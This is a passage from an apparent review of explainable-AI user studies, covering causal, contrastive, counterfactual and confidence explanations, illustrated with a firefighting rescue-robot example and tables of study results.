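The causal chain did significantly better than no explanation (p = 0.006) and than the list of variables (p = 0.034), but the extra detail brought no further gain. Trust did not differ significantly between the groups. Participants could ask both why the agent acted and why it had not done something else, so the causal chain may not account for all of the improvement. Being able to predict an agent's next move also doesn't mean that a person knows when to overrule it.

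The evidence on CEMA consists of ratings. Gyevnar and colleagues had 54 people explain the car's behaviour in their own words, then asked 200 others to rate a mixture of CEMA's explanations and the best human ones. CEMA's were rated at least as highly. Half the raters answered questions about trust before reading the explanations and half answered them afterwards. Trust was slightly higher in the second group, but they had read both kinds of explanation, so the difference can't be attributed to CEMA's alone. The experiment also doesn't show whether the higher trust was deserved, because nobody had to decide when to rely on the car.

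People seem to like explanations that mention a purpose. In *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, 54 people explained a car's behaviour in 14 traffic scenes, and 382 others rated the explanations. Explanations were rated as better and more trustworthy the more they seemed to refer to the car's goals, desires or intentions, and this was the best predictor of both ratings. Whether the writers thought a person or a computer was driving made no detectable difference. However, explanations of what had influenced the car scored about as well as explanations based on its goal, and both scored higher than explanations of what would have changed its behaviour. Many explanations mixed several kinds of content.

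This seems to conflict with the kitchen study, where a goal on its own scored 1.59 out of 5. One likely reason is that the people rating the car's behaviour did not know where it was going, whereas the kitchen user had given the robot its task. Like the kitchen user, the firefighter already knows the robot's goal, which is to find survivors, so a causal explanation helps her more if it tells her about the heat.

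Users who do not know an AI system's goal may struggle to work it out. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) asked 100 people to use explanations to identify the goals of agents playing the video game Ms. Pac-Man. The agents had been trained to pursue four goals, including losing a life quickly. People were right 53.0% of the time when they saw a video of what the agent had done in a similar situation, but 28.7% of the time when they read a sentence describing its next action, close to the 25% expected from guessing. They still rated the two explanations almost equally for understanding, at 3.56 and 3.50 out of 5.

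Ratings from a few experts are weak evidence that CausalXRL helps users. Eight experienced players of strategy games gave it average ratings above 4 out of 5 on most measures. When predicting what would happen next in a game, all eight were right with the causal graph, while four were right when they had SHAP values and could look back at earlier moments. So four people did better with the graph and none did worse. If the graph made no difference, all four differences would favour it by chance one time in sixteen. Zhang and colleagues call the study exploratory, and its most useful finding may be that one expert could not make sense of two arrows that formed a loop until the experimenter explained them. Sessions with a few experts are a good way to find such problems, but they cannot show how much a graph would help a firefighter who has no experimenter to explain it.

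The published test of AXIS had no human participants. Another language model, Claude 3.5, compared each explanation with an expert's account, rated its quality, and used it to predict the car's goal and next action. Correctness scores rose for all five language models tested, by 0.23 to 0.64 points on a five-point scale. Goal predictions improved for four of the five models, but next-action predictions for only two.

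These gains are probably overstated. AXIS produced an explanation in every round, and the researchers reported results for the one the judge scored highest on preference and correctness combined, while the comparison model had only one attempt. A language-model judge can cheaply check whether an explanation mentions the right causes, but not whether a person would understand it in a hurry or make a better decision because of it. As the judge, Claude also often marked explanations down for lacking exact times and distances, which people might find unnecessary. Gyevnár and colleagues recommend a study with human participants to check the judge's scores.

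## Contrastive explanations: why this and not that

A firefighter who asks why the robot proposes the east room usually has another room in mind, such as the north room. This alternative is called the foil, and the option the AI chose is called the fact. A contrastive explanation gives the differences between the two. Software can find these differences by subtracting the north room's terms in the robot's formula from the east room's.

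| Input | East | North | Calculation | Points for east over north |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat signal | 0.8 | 0.5 | 10 × 0.3 | +3 |
| Smoke | 0.4 | 0.1 | −5 × 0.3 | −1.5 |
| Distance | 10 m | 5 m | −0.2 × 5 | −1 |

The points add up to east's lead of 0.5. East is nearer than the average room but farther than north, so distance added a point when the baseline was an average room but counts against east here. Only the baseline has changed, from an average room to north. So when the formula is a plain sum, a contrastive explanation is an attribution measured from the foil, and the firefighter's question determines the baseline.

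The comparison also shows why the boiler matters. Heat is the only input that favours east over north, so if the boiler accounts for the heat, no other input supports east over north. The attribution measured from an average room did not show this, because distance also favoured east in that comparison.

### Why the answer is shorter

All three inputs differ between east and north, so the comparison removes none of them. If the formula also included the floor, the age of the building and the time since the alarm, those inputs would cancel out, because their values would be the same for both rooms. The philosopher Peter Lipton made this a rule, the difference condition. As *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) summarises it, an answer to "why this rather than that?" has to identify a causal difference.

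Winikoff applies the same idea to agents with stored goals and beliefs, using the foil to filter the full explanation. If a user asks the coffee-fetching office agent why it took its own staff card instead of a colleague's, only two of the explanation's six items remain: the agent had its own card, and it preferred using that one. The filter removes the goal of getting kitchen coffee because either card would have worked. It also removes the fact that a colleague was away from her office, which explains why the agent did not get coffee there but is irrelevant to the choice of card. The conditions for earlier actions are removed too, on the assumption that a user asks about the first step that surprised them.

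Winikoff generated 1,000 random goal trees and compared the lengths of full and contrastive explanations for their actions. Once full explanations exceeded about ten items, the median contrastive explanation stayed about the same length even as the full ones grew. Contrastive explanations therefore leave out the most when an agent's reasons are most complicated. But they only work if the software can determine which alternative the user has in mind.

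### Finding the foil

People often leave the foil out of their questions. When someone asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, he said it was because that was where the money was. He had explained why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the person wanted to know why he robbed banks rather than not robbing them. *Why Someone Asked "Why"* (Besch and Gerstenberg, 2026) uses this example to introduce an experiment on how listeners work out the missing foil.

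In one study, 200 people in four groups read the same 15 short stories. In one story, Sally opens a window. One group chose which alternative a person who asked "Why did Sally open the window?" had in mind, such as turning on the air conditioning. The other groups judged what could happen next, which alternative was closest to what happened, or what could have happened instead. The first group's choices correlated most strongly with judgements of what could have happened instead (0.82), followed by closeness (0.62) and expectations formed before the event (0.58). So a system that has to guess which alternative a user has in mind should look for one the user would consider likely after seeing the outcome, which may not be the option most similar to the one the system chose.

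Language models varied in how well they did the same task. Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters picked the most common human choice in 12 of the 15 stories, and GPT-5.2 did so in 10. Two much smaller models did so in six and five, close to the roughly five expected from guessing among the three options. Newer models now exist and may do better.

An AI system can ask the user to name the foil so that it doesn't have to guess. Otherwise it can use its own second choice or predict what the user would have chosen. The choice of foil can change the explanation completely. Suppose the building also has a west room with a heat signal of 0.6, a smoke reading of 0.2 and a distance of 20 metres. It scores 6 − 1 − 4 = 1, so north is still the robot's second choice. But a neighbour has told the firefighter that someone sleeps in the west room, so she expected the robot to propose it.

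| Foil | Heat signal | Smoke | Distance | East's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | +3 | −1.5 | −1 | 0.5 |
| West | +2 | −1 | +2 | 3 |

If the robot compares east with north, its explanation will mention that east is farther away, even though east is closer than the west room, which she has in mind. She also won't learn that the west room's distance counted against it as much as its heat did. Knowing that, she could have objected that ten extra metres matter little if someone is asleep there.

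Some of the explanations Winikoff tested on people show the same problem. In one case, a robot making pancakes flips one with a spatula when the first side is ready. The foil was tossing the pancake in the air, so the contrastive explanation included only that the robot had a spatula, not that the pancake was ready to turn. Participants preferred the full explanation, and Winikoff suggests that they had not considered tossing the pancake as an alternative.

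The fault is even easier to see in another of his cases. A rescue drone has agreed to guide a first responder, but its battery is low, so it flies towards a charging station instead. The contrastive explanation was that the drone flew there rather than charging straight away because it had not yet reached the station. Most people would want to know why it was not guiding the responder, but the explanation left out the low battery. Participants preferred the full explanation here too.

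Winikoff recommends letting users name the foil. When they don't, his method considers every alternative the agent could have taken at that point and keeps any item that helps explain the choice over at least one of them. This lowers the risk of leaving out the answer, but it shortens the explanation less than a single named foil would.

### When the user names the foil

*CE-MRS* (Schneider, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a system for people who check plans for teams of rescue robots. A user might ask why the plan does not send the dump truck to clear a particular pile of debris. The software works out a plan that does send the truck there, with a new schedule and new routes, and compares it with the original. If the new plan is impossible, the explanation gives the cause. Otherwise, it shows how much longer or shorter the work would take, leaving out small differences.

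The researchers tested the system on 22 people, who each checked six plans for four robots and seven tasks. Four of the plans were based on faulty data, with five errors in each. In one example, the explanation showed that a debris task would take 154% longer if the dump truck did it instead of the ambulance, and listed the truck's speed as 4 metres per second and the ambulance's as 40. The ambulance's true speed was 8, so a user who knew the robots could spot the mistake.

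Half the participants used this system. The rest used an earlier contrastive method that showed the changes in time in a table and gave only an error message if the user's alternative was impossible.

| Measure | New explanations | Earlier method |
|---|---|---|
| Errors corrected | 62.7% | 29.5% |
| Unnecessary corrections, on average | 1.33 | 5.24 |
| Right about whether the final plan was correct | 18.2% | 22.7% |

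Both groups saw contrastive explanations, so the experiment doesn't show whether these explanations work better than other types. It does suggest that a contrast is more useful when it includes the facts behind the difference, such as what each robot can carry. Neither group was good at judging whether any errors remained. This is a natural limit of letting users choose the alternatives, because they only get explanations for the ones they think to ask about.

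### When the system predicts the user's choice

A user may not know which alternative to ask about, or may not have time to ask. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) therefore tried to predict the alternative a user had in mind. They wanted to help people learn to decide well without the AI. They argue that a one-sided explanation, which gives reasons only for the AI's choice, does little for someone who had a different answer in mind, because it doesn't show them what was wrong with that answer.

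They had to choose the best of seven exercises for a fictional person. Natalie, for example, is 62, wants to build muscle and become more flexible, and likes indoor group activities. The AI suggests pilates. A second model, trained on choices that people made without help, predicts that many would choose resistance training, so that becomes the foil. The software multiplies each exercise's features by the AI's weights and subtracts the results for resistance training from those for pilates, as in the comparison of east with north, so positive differences favour pilates and negative ones favour resistance training.

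A language model, GPT-4, then turns the differences into sentences. The explanation for Natalie is that pilates does more for flexibility, although resistance training may build more muscle. It leaves out that she likes group activities, which the one-sided explanation included. For the robot, the second model could learn from the rooms that firefighters chose in past searches. If they usually picked the nearest room, the explanation would be "North is nearer and has less smoke, but the heat signal in east is stronger."

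The researchers trained the second model on only 100 choices by 20 people. In 69% of cases, it correctly predicted which of two exercises a person would prefer, compared with 50% for guessing. Its foil differed from the AI's own second choice in more than a third of cases, so the two methods often produce different explanations.

The experiment included 628 people. They first chose exercises for five characters on their own, then for 14 with whatever help their group received, and finally for another five on their own. The AI was right for ten of the 14, while people without help usually get about 30% right. In one group, people made their own choice before seeing the AI's, and the explanation used their choice as the foil. Another group saw explanations with a foil picked at random. The table gives scores on the final test, adjusted for how well people did at the start, and how often they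 followed the AI when it was wrong.

| Group | Right on the final test | Followed wrong suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 32% | – |
| One-sided explanation | 39% | 58% |
| Contrast with a random foil | 41% | 54% |
| Contrast with the person's own choice | 43% | 59% |
| Contrast with a predicted choice | 47% | 58% |

People who saw the predicted foil learned significantly more than those who saw one-sided explanations (p = 0.02). The gain was eight percentage points, or less than half a question on a five-question test. The evidence that the predicted foil worked better than a random one was weaker (p = 0.09), perhaps because a random exercise was often a sensible alternative. Using the person's own choice as the foil had no significant advantage over a one-sided explanation.

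Contrastive explanations did not improve decisions made with the AI's help. Accuracy on the 14 characters was 58% with one-sided explanations, 56% when the foil was predicted and 57% when it was the person's own choice, and these differences were not significant. Overreliance did not fall either. Earlier experiments had found that people follow wrong advice less often if they decide for themselves first, but here the group that decided first followed it as often as the others. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that an explanation aimed directly at a person's own answer is especially persuasive.

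The predicted foil was also never the right answer. When the AI was right, the foil was the most likely human mistake, and when the AI was wrong, the foil was wrong too. The researchers could arrange this because they had an expert's answers, but a working system can't, because it can't detect when its own answer is wrong. If a firefighter would rightly choose the north room and the robot wrongly proposes the east room, a contrastive explanation gives her reasons to abandon the better choice. The experiment could not measure how often people would abandon a correct choice that the system had predicted as the foil.

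Participants who rejected the AI's suggestion were also more likely to choose the foil if the explanation had mentioned it. They chose a random foil about as often as a predicted one. A badly chosen foil can therefore both confuse users and steer them towards an option they would not have considered.

Among participants given a predicted foil, those who scored high on an open-mindedness questionnaire got 52% right on the final test, compared with 42% for those who scored low. Participants who saw two options before deciding felt freer in their choice than those who saw only the AI's option. Those who had their own choice criticised felt less competent than the other groups with AI help, although they had learned about as much. How competent people felt was unrelated to how much they had learned.

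All participants were online workers doing one short task, and the researchers did not test whether the learning lasted. They also excluded people who scored below 20% with the AI's help. This may make the groups with AI look better compared with the group without it, but it is less likely to explain the differences between types of explanation.

### Whether people prefer contrasts

Winikoff compared contrastive explanations with full explanations and with no explanation, using the pancake robot and the rescue drone. He analysed answers from 104 people, who each saw three situations with each machine. When he showed them both kinds of explanation, they preferred the contrastive one in two situations and the full one in two, including the cases of the spatula and the low battery. They had no significant preference in the other two. The groups also gave the two kinds similar ratings for quality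 and level of detail.

The difference in trust was clearer. On a five-point scale, people who saw contrastive explanations gave the pancake robot a median of 3.5 and the drone 3.67, about half a point more than people who saw full explanations. People who saw no explanation gave 3.33 and 3.5, which was not significantly different from either group. In two situations, people who saw no explanation were more confident that the machine had acted correctly than people who saw a full one. So contrastive explanations may have scored higher than full ones mainly because full explanations lowered trust. The machines behaved correctly throughout and nobody had to decide whether to follow them, so the study cannot show whether people would have trusted a faulty machine too much.

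In *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (2026), people who supervised a ship's collision-avoidance system found that comparing its manoeuvre with alternatives helped them understand its reasoning. A contrast can be shorter than a full explanation, but it can still take more effort than no explanation. The supervisors also reported more workload with the comparisons, probably because they had more to read.

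Wu's (2024) bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *The influence of robot explanations on human-robot teamwork for firefighting*, came closer to the firefighter's situation. Wu added contrasts to a robot's feature attributions and tested them on 40 people in a simulated fire. Participants who saw the contrasts trusted the robot's abilities more but were less satisfied with its explanations. They also disagreed with the robot less often, which helps only if the robot is right.

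Preferences also depend on the decision and the person. In *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025), Ahn, Alikhani and colleagues asked 698 people to imagine receiving an AI's decision about a loan, a journey, a medical risk or a film. Each person ranked six explanations of one decision. The complete explanation listed all the causes. One contrastive explanation compared the person with someone who had received the opposite result, and another compared them with their own past. The others were a counterfactual and two comparisons with similar cases.

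Complete explanations ranked highest overall, but not for every decision.

| Decision | Explanations that did well |
|---|---|
| Refused loan | The counterfactual and the comparison with someone who got a loan, ahead of the complete explanation |
| Late arrival | The comparison with the person's usual journey, about level with the complete explanation |
| High medical risk | The comparison with someone at low risk, about level with the complete explanation |

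This pattern makes sense if people want a contrast when the foil is obvious. A refused applicant wants to know why the bank did not say yes, and a late driver compares the journey with the usual one, but a recommended film has no obvious foil.

Shorter explanations made it easier for people to pick out what was important, but people felt the complete explanation helped them understand the decision better. People with more education were more likely to find the complete explanation understandable. However, most of the measured links between personal traits and preferences were too weak for a designer to predict which explanation a particular person would want.

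Participants' written comments showed why a single comparison could not suit everyone. Some disliked comparisons with other people because everyone's circumstances are different, while others wanted to see how they compared with people like themselves. Many favoured explanations that mentioned a factor they already believed was decisive, such as income for a loan. Readers can therefore approve of an explanation that leaves out most factors because it confirms what they already think. Ahn and colleagues collected only rankings and opinions, so they could not tell whether the preferred explanations also corrected participants' mistakes.

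## Counterfactual explanations: what would have changed the decision

East leads north by only 0.5 points, so a small change in one of east's readings would have made the robot propose north. A counterfactual explanation describes such a change. With the robot's formula, the change needed in a reading is the lead divided by that reading's weight. The heat signal has a weight of 10, so the change needed is 0.5 ÷ 10 = 0.05.

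| Reading in east | Actual value | North wins if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Heat signal | 0.8 | below 0.75 |
| Smoke | 0.4 | above 0.5 |
| Distance | 10 m | above 12.5 m |

In each row, everything else stays the same, including north's score. Most machine-learning models have no formula that a designer could solve like this, so software has to search for a change that would alter the decision.

### Searching for the smallest change

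The altered input should get the desired outcome, but it should also stay close to the real one. Software can combine these two aims in a single cost and look for the altered input that makes it as low as possible:

cost(x′) = λ × loss(f(x′), y) + distance(x, x′)

Here x is the real input, x′ is an altered input, f(x′) is the model's output for x′, and y is the desired outcome. The prediction loss measures how far f(x′) is from y, and λ (lambda) sets how heavily that loss counts compared with the distance between x and x′.

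To compare changes in heat, smoke and distance, the designer has to put them on a common scale. Suppose rooms typically differ by 0.2 in heat signal, 0.2 in smoke and 5 metres in distance. As a fraction of these typical differences, the heat signal would have to change by 0.25, or either smoke or distance by 0.5, to change the decision. Heat needs the smallest change, so the search returns "if the heat signal in east had been below 0.75, the robot would have proposed north". In a building where heat signals typically differ by only 0.05, the same heat change would count as 1, and smoke or distance would be the better answer.

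The value of λ matters because changing nothing always has a distance of zero. Suppose the loss is the number of points by which east still leads, which is 0.5 for the original readings. If λ is 0.4, changing nothing gives a total of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. Lowering the heat signal gives 0.25, so the search returns the original readings. If λ is 2, changing nothing gives a total of 1, and lowering the heat signal has the lower total. Software can therefore raise λ until the result has the desired outcome.

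How distance is calculated also affects how many readings change. If it is the sum of the separate changes, the closest counterfactual changes heat alone. If it is the straight-line distance, a counterfactual that lowers heat by 0.034, raises smoke by 0.017 and adds 0.42 metres is slightly closer, at a distance of 0.21, but a firefighter would find it much harder to use. VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions*, list three measures that guide such searches: similarity to the real input, sparsity (how few features change) and validity (how reliably the change gets the desired outcome).

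Researchers have developed several hundred algorithms for generating counterfactuals, according to the review *Imaginative Thought*. They have tested far fewer on people. *Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022) cites a survey of 117 papers on counterfactual explanation, only 21% of which included any user testing.

### Changes that are possible and within the user's power

The nearest change that would alter a decision may be impossible. Designers can rule out some impossible changes by limiting the search. In *Do Explanations Improve the Quality of AI-assisted Human Decisions?*, Ibrahim, Ghassemi and Alhanai (2023) generated counterfactuals about criminal defendants and allowed only ages between 18 and 96. Limits on single features don't prevent unlikely combinations, such as a room on fire with no smoke, so some methods also favour inputs that resemble real cases.

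However, VanNostrand and colleagues describe an experiment by Kuhl and others in which people playing Alien Zoo, an abstract learning game, learned faster from the closest counterfactuals than from more plausible ones. This may be because two nearly identical cases with different outcomes show more precisely where the threshold lies.

A possible change may still be beyond the user's control. *From Facts to Foils* (Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang, 2025) addresses this problem for smart homes, where rules control devices such as lamps. The software it describes generally discards changes that nobody can make, such as different weather. It then ranks the rest by how many things change, how much they change, when they change and how unusual the states involved are.

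Suppose a rule turns on the living-room lamp whenever the television is on, and a resident wonders why the lamp isn't off. The counterfactual explanation is that the lamp would be off if the television were off. If another rule keeps turning the television back on, switching it off won't keep the lamp off, so the software also looks for a way to stop that rule.

The firefighter's options look different.

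| Reading | Can she check it? | Can she change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Heat signal | Yes, by finding out whether the boiler is running | Perhaps, by turning off the boiler |
| Smoke | Yes, by looking or taking her own reading | She could let smoke out, but that would favour east |
| Distance | Yes, by seeing whether the 10-metre route is clear | Only by blocking the route |

A filter that keeps only changes she can make would remove distance, although distance may be the easiest reading to check. If debris blocks the corridor and the way round adds more than 2.5 metres, the robot should have proposed north by its own formula. The heat threshold is just as useful. The contrastive explanation directed her to the boiler, and the counterfactual shows that even a little boiler heat would reverse the proposal, since anything above 0.05 of the 0.8 signal is enough.

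The difference comes from what the two users want. A refused loan applicant wants another decision, and a change that gets the loan approved is a success whether or not the model judges risk well. Researchers call this recourse. The firefighter wants to find survivors. She could make the robot propose north by piling debris in the corridor, but that wouldn't help her find them. For her, a counterfactual is mainly useful for judging the advice, because it shows how large an error would change it. If the heat sensor is only accurate to within 0.1, its error alone could account for east's lead.

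She also has to remember that each threshold assumes the other reading is unchanged. If the true heat signal is 0.77 and the true smoke reading is 0.45, neither has crossed its threshold, but east scores 7.7 − 2.25 − 2 = 3.45 and north scores higher.

### A single point or a range

Many counterfactual explanations give one altered case, known as a point. The robot might report that it would have proposed north if east had had a heat signal of 0.74, smoke of 0.4 and a distance of 10 metres. If the firefighter then measures a heat signal of 0.74 and smoke of 0.35, her readings are very close to that point, but east scores 3.65 and the robot still proposes it. A heat signal of 0.6 and smoke of 0.4 are much farther from the point, and north outscores east by a wide margin.

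A region avoids this problem by giving a range for every input. For example, the robot always chooses north when the heat signal is below 0.75, smoke is at least 0.4 and the distance is at least 10 metres. It also chooses north in some cases outside this region, so the region can't be used to predict the choice for readings outside it.

VanNostrand and colleagues compared points and regions with 252 people, who imagined that a model had rejected their loan applications. The model used the applicant's income, a co-applicant's income, and the size and term of the loan. In one example, the point gave an applicant income of $854 and the region gave a range of $412 to $1,013. Participants saw either points or regions, as a table, a sentence or a set of number lines.

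Each participant answered 12 questions. Four asked which change was most likely to get an application approved, and four asked whether a new application would succeed. The other four described an accepted application and asked which feature could get it rejected if it changed slightly. This last skill matters because an applicant's finances may change while the bank is deciding.

| Measure | Points | Regions |
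|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, out of 12 | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Self-rated understanding, out of 25 | 13.49 | 18.33 |
| Predictions marked "very likely", out of 4 | 1.31 | 2.17 |

Regions did significantly better on all three measures and on each kind of question. People understood tables, sentences and number lines about equally well, with no detectable difference, but those with number lines finished the questions in 6.0 minutes on average, compared with 8.2 minutes for those with sentences.

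Participants' written comments help explain the gap. Of the 125 people who saw points, 45 described judging an application by how close it was to the point, which is the mistake the firefighter would make with a smoke reading of 0.35. People who saw regions could check whether each value fell inside its range, so for some of the questions they could almost read the answer off the explanation. That is a fair test for recourse, because an applicant has to make the same check before applying again.

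The advantage depends on the region being reliable. The method in this experiment guarantees that every application inside the region would succeed. Some other methods don't, and an applicant who trusted the ranges they give could waste a lot of effort. The experiment had no group without explanations, so it can't show how much either kind helped.

People who felt they understood the model better also answered more questions correctly, whereas ratings of predictability in the restaurant-review experiment had almost no simple correlation with performance. But regions raised both felt understanding and the number of correct answers, and the analysis did not separate this effect from people's ability to judge their own understanding.

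### Working out why an agent failed

Someone who works with a robot sometimes wants to change what it does. If the robot stops in a corridor instead of entering a room, a firefighter working with it needs to know what to fix. She can't retrain the robot, but she may be able to open a door.

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to produce counterfactuals for this purpose as pictures. The method uses a world model, a neural network that an agent learns during training to predict what will happen after each action. The user names the action the agent should have taken, and the world model predicts the situation that would have followed. A second network, trained on the same experience in reverse order, then works back from that situation to the one that should have come before it. For the firefighter, the result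 might be a picture of the same corridor with the door open.

The researchers tested the pictures on 70 people, who watched agents try to make coffee in a simple video game. The recipes were fictional, with ingredients such as lava, so nobody could rely on common sense. In each of four scenarios, the researchers had moved, blocked or removed an object, and the agent failed or worked inefficiently.

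All participants saw a video of the agent and four snapshots from it. For 37 participants, each snapshot came with a picture of what the agent had expected to see. Everyone then chose one of four objects and one of four descriptions of what had happened to it, so a random guess had a 1 in 16 chance of being right.

| What the researchers had done | Right with the pictures | Right without them |
|---|---|---|
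| Removed an object the recipe didn't need | 27% | 3% |
| Moved an object the recipe needed | 86% | 33% |
| Blocked an object the recipe needed | 62% | 27% |
| Removed an object the recipe needed | 84% | 42% |
| All scenarios | 65% | 27% |

This is a large effect. People who saw the pictures also reported significantly less workload and took about as long per scenario (3.55 minutes against 3.68).

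The conditions were very favourable, however, because Singh and colleagues deliberately trained each agent in a kitchen where nothing ever moved. The agent's expectation was therefore close to a picture of the original kitchen, and participants could find the fault by comparing two images. No single picture could show the expected corridor for a robot trained in hundreds of buildings. The researchers also warn that their method may predict poorly in situations that were rare in the agent's training.

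The control group had no explanation, so a causal sentence such as "the agent is looking for the missing cow" might have worked as well as the pictures. No one tried to repair the kitchen and rerun the agent, which would have shown whether the pictures help people get the behaviour they want. People who saw the pictures also trusted the agent more, even though they had watched it go wrong four times. They may have been expressing trust in the error reports, or found a failure less worrying once they understood it.

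### Causal or counterfactual

Warren and colleagues compared causal and counterfactual sentences. Their 127 participants learned to predict the output of an invented app, SafeLimit, which estimates whether a person has drunk too much alcohol to drive. The app used five features: units of alcohol, body weight, how long the person had been drinking, gender, and whether their stomach was full or empty.

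Participants first made 40 predictions. After each one, they saw the right answer and a sentence that depended on their group. When the person was over the limit, the causal group read "John is over the limit because he drank 4 units". The counterfactual group read that he would have been under it with 3 units instead of 4, and a control group read only that he was over the limit. Everyone then made 40 more predictions without feedback or explanations.

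| Group | Correct predictions | Satisfaction, out of 40 | Trust, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| Control | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

The counterfactual group predicted significantly better than the control group, by about two items in every 40. The causal group scored between them and did not differ significantly from either. However, the counterfactual group reported clearly higher satisfaction and trust than the causal group, although neither differed significantly from the controls on these measures.

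The two sentences also contained different amounts of information. Participants already knew that John had drunk 4 units, so the causal sentence added only that this was the reason he was over the limit. The counterfactual also showed that the limit for someone like John lay between 3 and 4 units. A causal explanation that included the rule ("John is over the limit because someone of his weight can drink at most 3 units in that time") might have helped participants as much as the counterfactual did. The experiment therefore gives little reason to prefer counterfactuals to fuller causal explanations, such as the chains of events in the StarCraft experiment.

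Warren and colleagues also compared categorical features, which take one of a few separate values (gender and stomach fullness), with continuous ones (units, weight and drinking time). People predicted more accurately when they had to consider gender than when they had to consider any continuous feature. Their accuracy improved between the two halves of the experiment on the categorical features but not on the continuous ones.

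This happened in all three groups, so explanations did not cause it. Drinking time took 60 values in the experiment and gender only two, so the number of values may matter more than the kind of feature. A robot's designer might conclude that "thick smoke instead of thin smoke" is easier to follow than "0.5 instead of 0.4", but the firefighter would then lose the exact threshold, which she would need for a comparison with her own reading.

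Psychologists have reason to expect counterfactuals to take more effort to understand than causal statements, because a person has to think about both the real situation and an imagined one. An example is "if the smoke had been thicker, the robot would have proposed north". Warren and colleagues cite eye-tracking research in which people looked at one picture when they heard a causal statement and at several when they heard a counterfactual. Considering both possibilities may help people reason about causes, but it may also slow them down.

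The smart-home study by Trapp and colleagues fits this account. They asked 17 people to compare counterfactuals with causal explanations. Participants found the language of causal explanations simpler and preferred them when short of time. They preferred counterfactuals for showing what to do, especially when they wanted to fix a problem. Seventeen people are too few to show how common these preferences are, and the study did not measure whether people acted better or faster with the explanation they preferred. Both situations can occur in the same search. The firefighter may want only "strong heat in east" while she is choosing a room, but if the robot then refuses to move, she may want to know what would make it go in.

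Preferences may also depend on a person's role. *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study of clinical scenarios with physicians and people standing in for patients. Both groups valued causal and mechanistic explanations, but the patient stand-ins reported significantly higher satisfaction with counterfactual ones. This would make sense if patients want to know how they could change a result, while physicians want to check the reasoning behind a diagnosis.

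### Judging the AI's advice

Counterfactuals have a weaker record when a person has to decide whether the AI is right. Ibrahim and colleagues asked 559 people to estimate, on a scale from 0 to 10, how likely each of 30 real defendants was to commit another crime before trial. Some saw only the defendant's profile, and others also saw a model's risk score. The rest saw both and an explanation, either a SHAP attribution or three altered profiles that would have moved the score across the line between high and lower risk.

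Counterfactuals and attributions helped people assess the model in different ways, but neither improved the accuracy, fairness and reliability of people's own predictions all at once. A counterfactual can show that the model would have rated a defendant as low risk if they were older. A judge could use this to object to how the model treats age, but can't learn from it whether the defendant will commit a crime. The model also predicted reoffending only modestly well. Given one person who reoffended and one who did not, it would rank them correctly about 68% of the time.

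Advice about where to search is closer to the firefighter's problem. In *Autonomous Justification for Enabling Explainable Decision Support in Human-Robot Teaming* (2023), Luebbers, Tabrez and colleagues had people hunt for buried treasure in a maze with the help of drones. Players had two rounds of 60 turns and could move one square or dig each turn. The drones flew ahead with unreliable sensors, kept updating a map of where treasure was likely to be, and recommended a path. When a new recommendation differed enough from what the player probably expected, the game showed the old path in grey and explained the change in one of four ways.

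| Explanation | What the player saw |
|---|---|
| Overall outcome | A sentence comparing how many treasures the player would find on average with the new path and the old one |
| Next outcome | A sentence comparing how many moves it would take on average to find a treasure |
| Full map | A heatmap of the whole maze that alternated between the old and new probabilities, with the figures for both destinations |
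| Two places | The same alternating display, but only for the two destinations |

Luebbers and colleagues call all four explanations counterfactual because each compares the new advice with the old. Under the definitions used here, the two sentences are contrastive because they compare two paths in the same maze. The maps are closer to counterfactuals because they show the earlier probabilities that led the drones to recommend the other path. For the rescue robot, a sentence might be "searching east first should find a survivor in three minutes, and north in five". A map would show the heat in both rooms before and after the latest readings.

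The analysis covers 91 players, with 17 to 19 in each group, including a group that saw no explanations.

| Group | Moves that followed the advice | Treasures found | Seconds per move when the advice changed | Trust, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall outcome | 84.7% | 9.28 | 1.74 | 4.15 |
| Next outcome | 81.5% | 8.47 | 1.66 | 3.94 |
| Full map | 70.7% | 7.00 | 2.49 | 5.23 |
| Two places | 75.5% | 7.78 | 3.39 | 4.80 |
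| No explanation | 70.5% | 6.32 | 1.85 | 4.87 |

Players who read either kind of sentence found 8.89 treasures on average, significantly more than those who saw maps (7.38) or no explanation (6.32). The difference between maps and no explanation was not significant. Players who read sentences also made quicker moves than those who saw maps. Reported workload did not differ detectably between the groups.

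However, players who saw maps trusted the drones more, thought them more intelligent and found the explanations easier to interpret than players who read sentences did. Neither group's trust differed significantly from that of players who got no explanations.

The sentences seem to have worked by persuading people. The drones' advice was good, and the more often players followed it, the more treasures they found (a correlation of 0.77). Players could not check the predicted number of treasures. Luebbers and colleagues point out that the same sentences would probably have made players do worse if the advice had been bad. They recommend such sentences when the robot is much more competent than the person or time is very short, and maps when the person has expertise that the robot lacks.

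The firefighter who knows about the boiler has that kind of expertise. A map with a bright spot where the boiler stands would let her see the robot's mistake, but a prediction of three minutes versus five would not. The experiment did not test this, because the players had no information about the maze that the drones lacked, and the drones never gave consistently bad advice.

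## Confidence explanations: how likely the AI is to be right

A confidence explanation helps the firefighter decide whether to follow the robot's advice, because it shows how often proposals like this one turn out to be right. But it gives no reasons for the advice. She learns nothing about heat, smoke or distance from the robot's 70%, and it would not lead her to the boiler.

### When to follow the advice

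If a mistake would be equally bad either way, the firefighter should follow the robot when its chance of being right is higher than her own. If she would have chosen north and thinks she is right about 60% of the time in situations like this, she should search east, because the robot's 70% is higher. If she has heard a voice from the north room and is 80% sure, she should go north.

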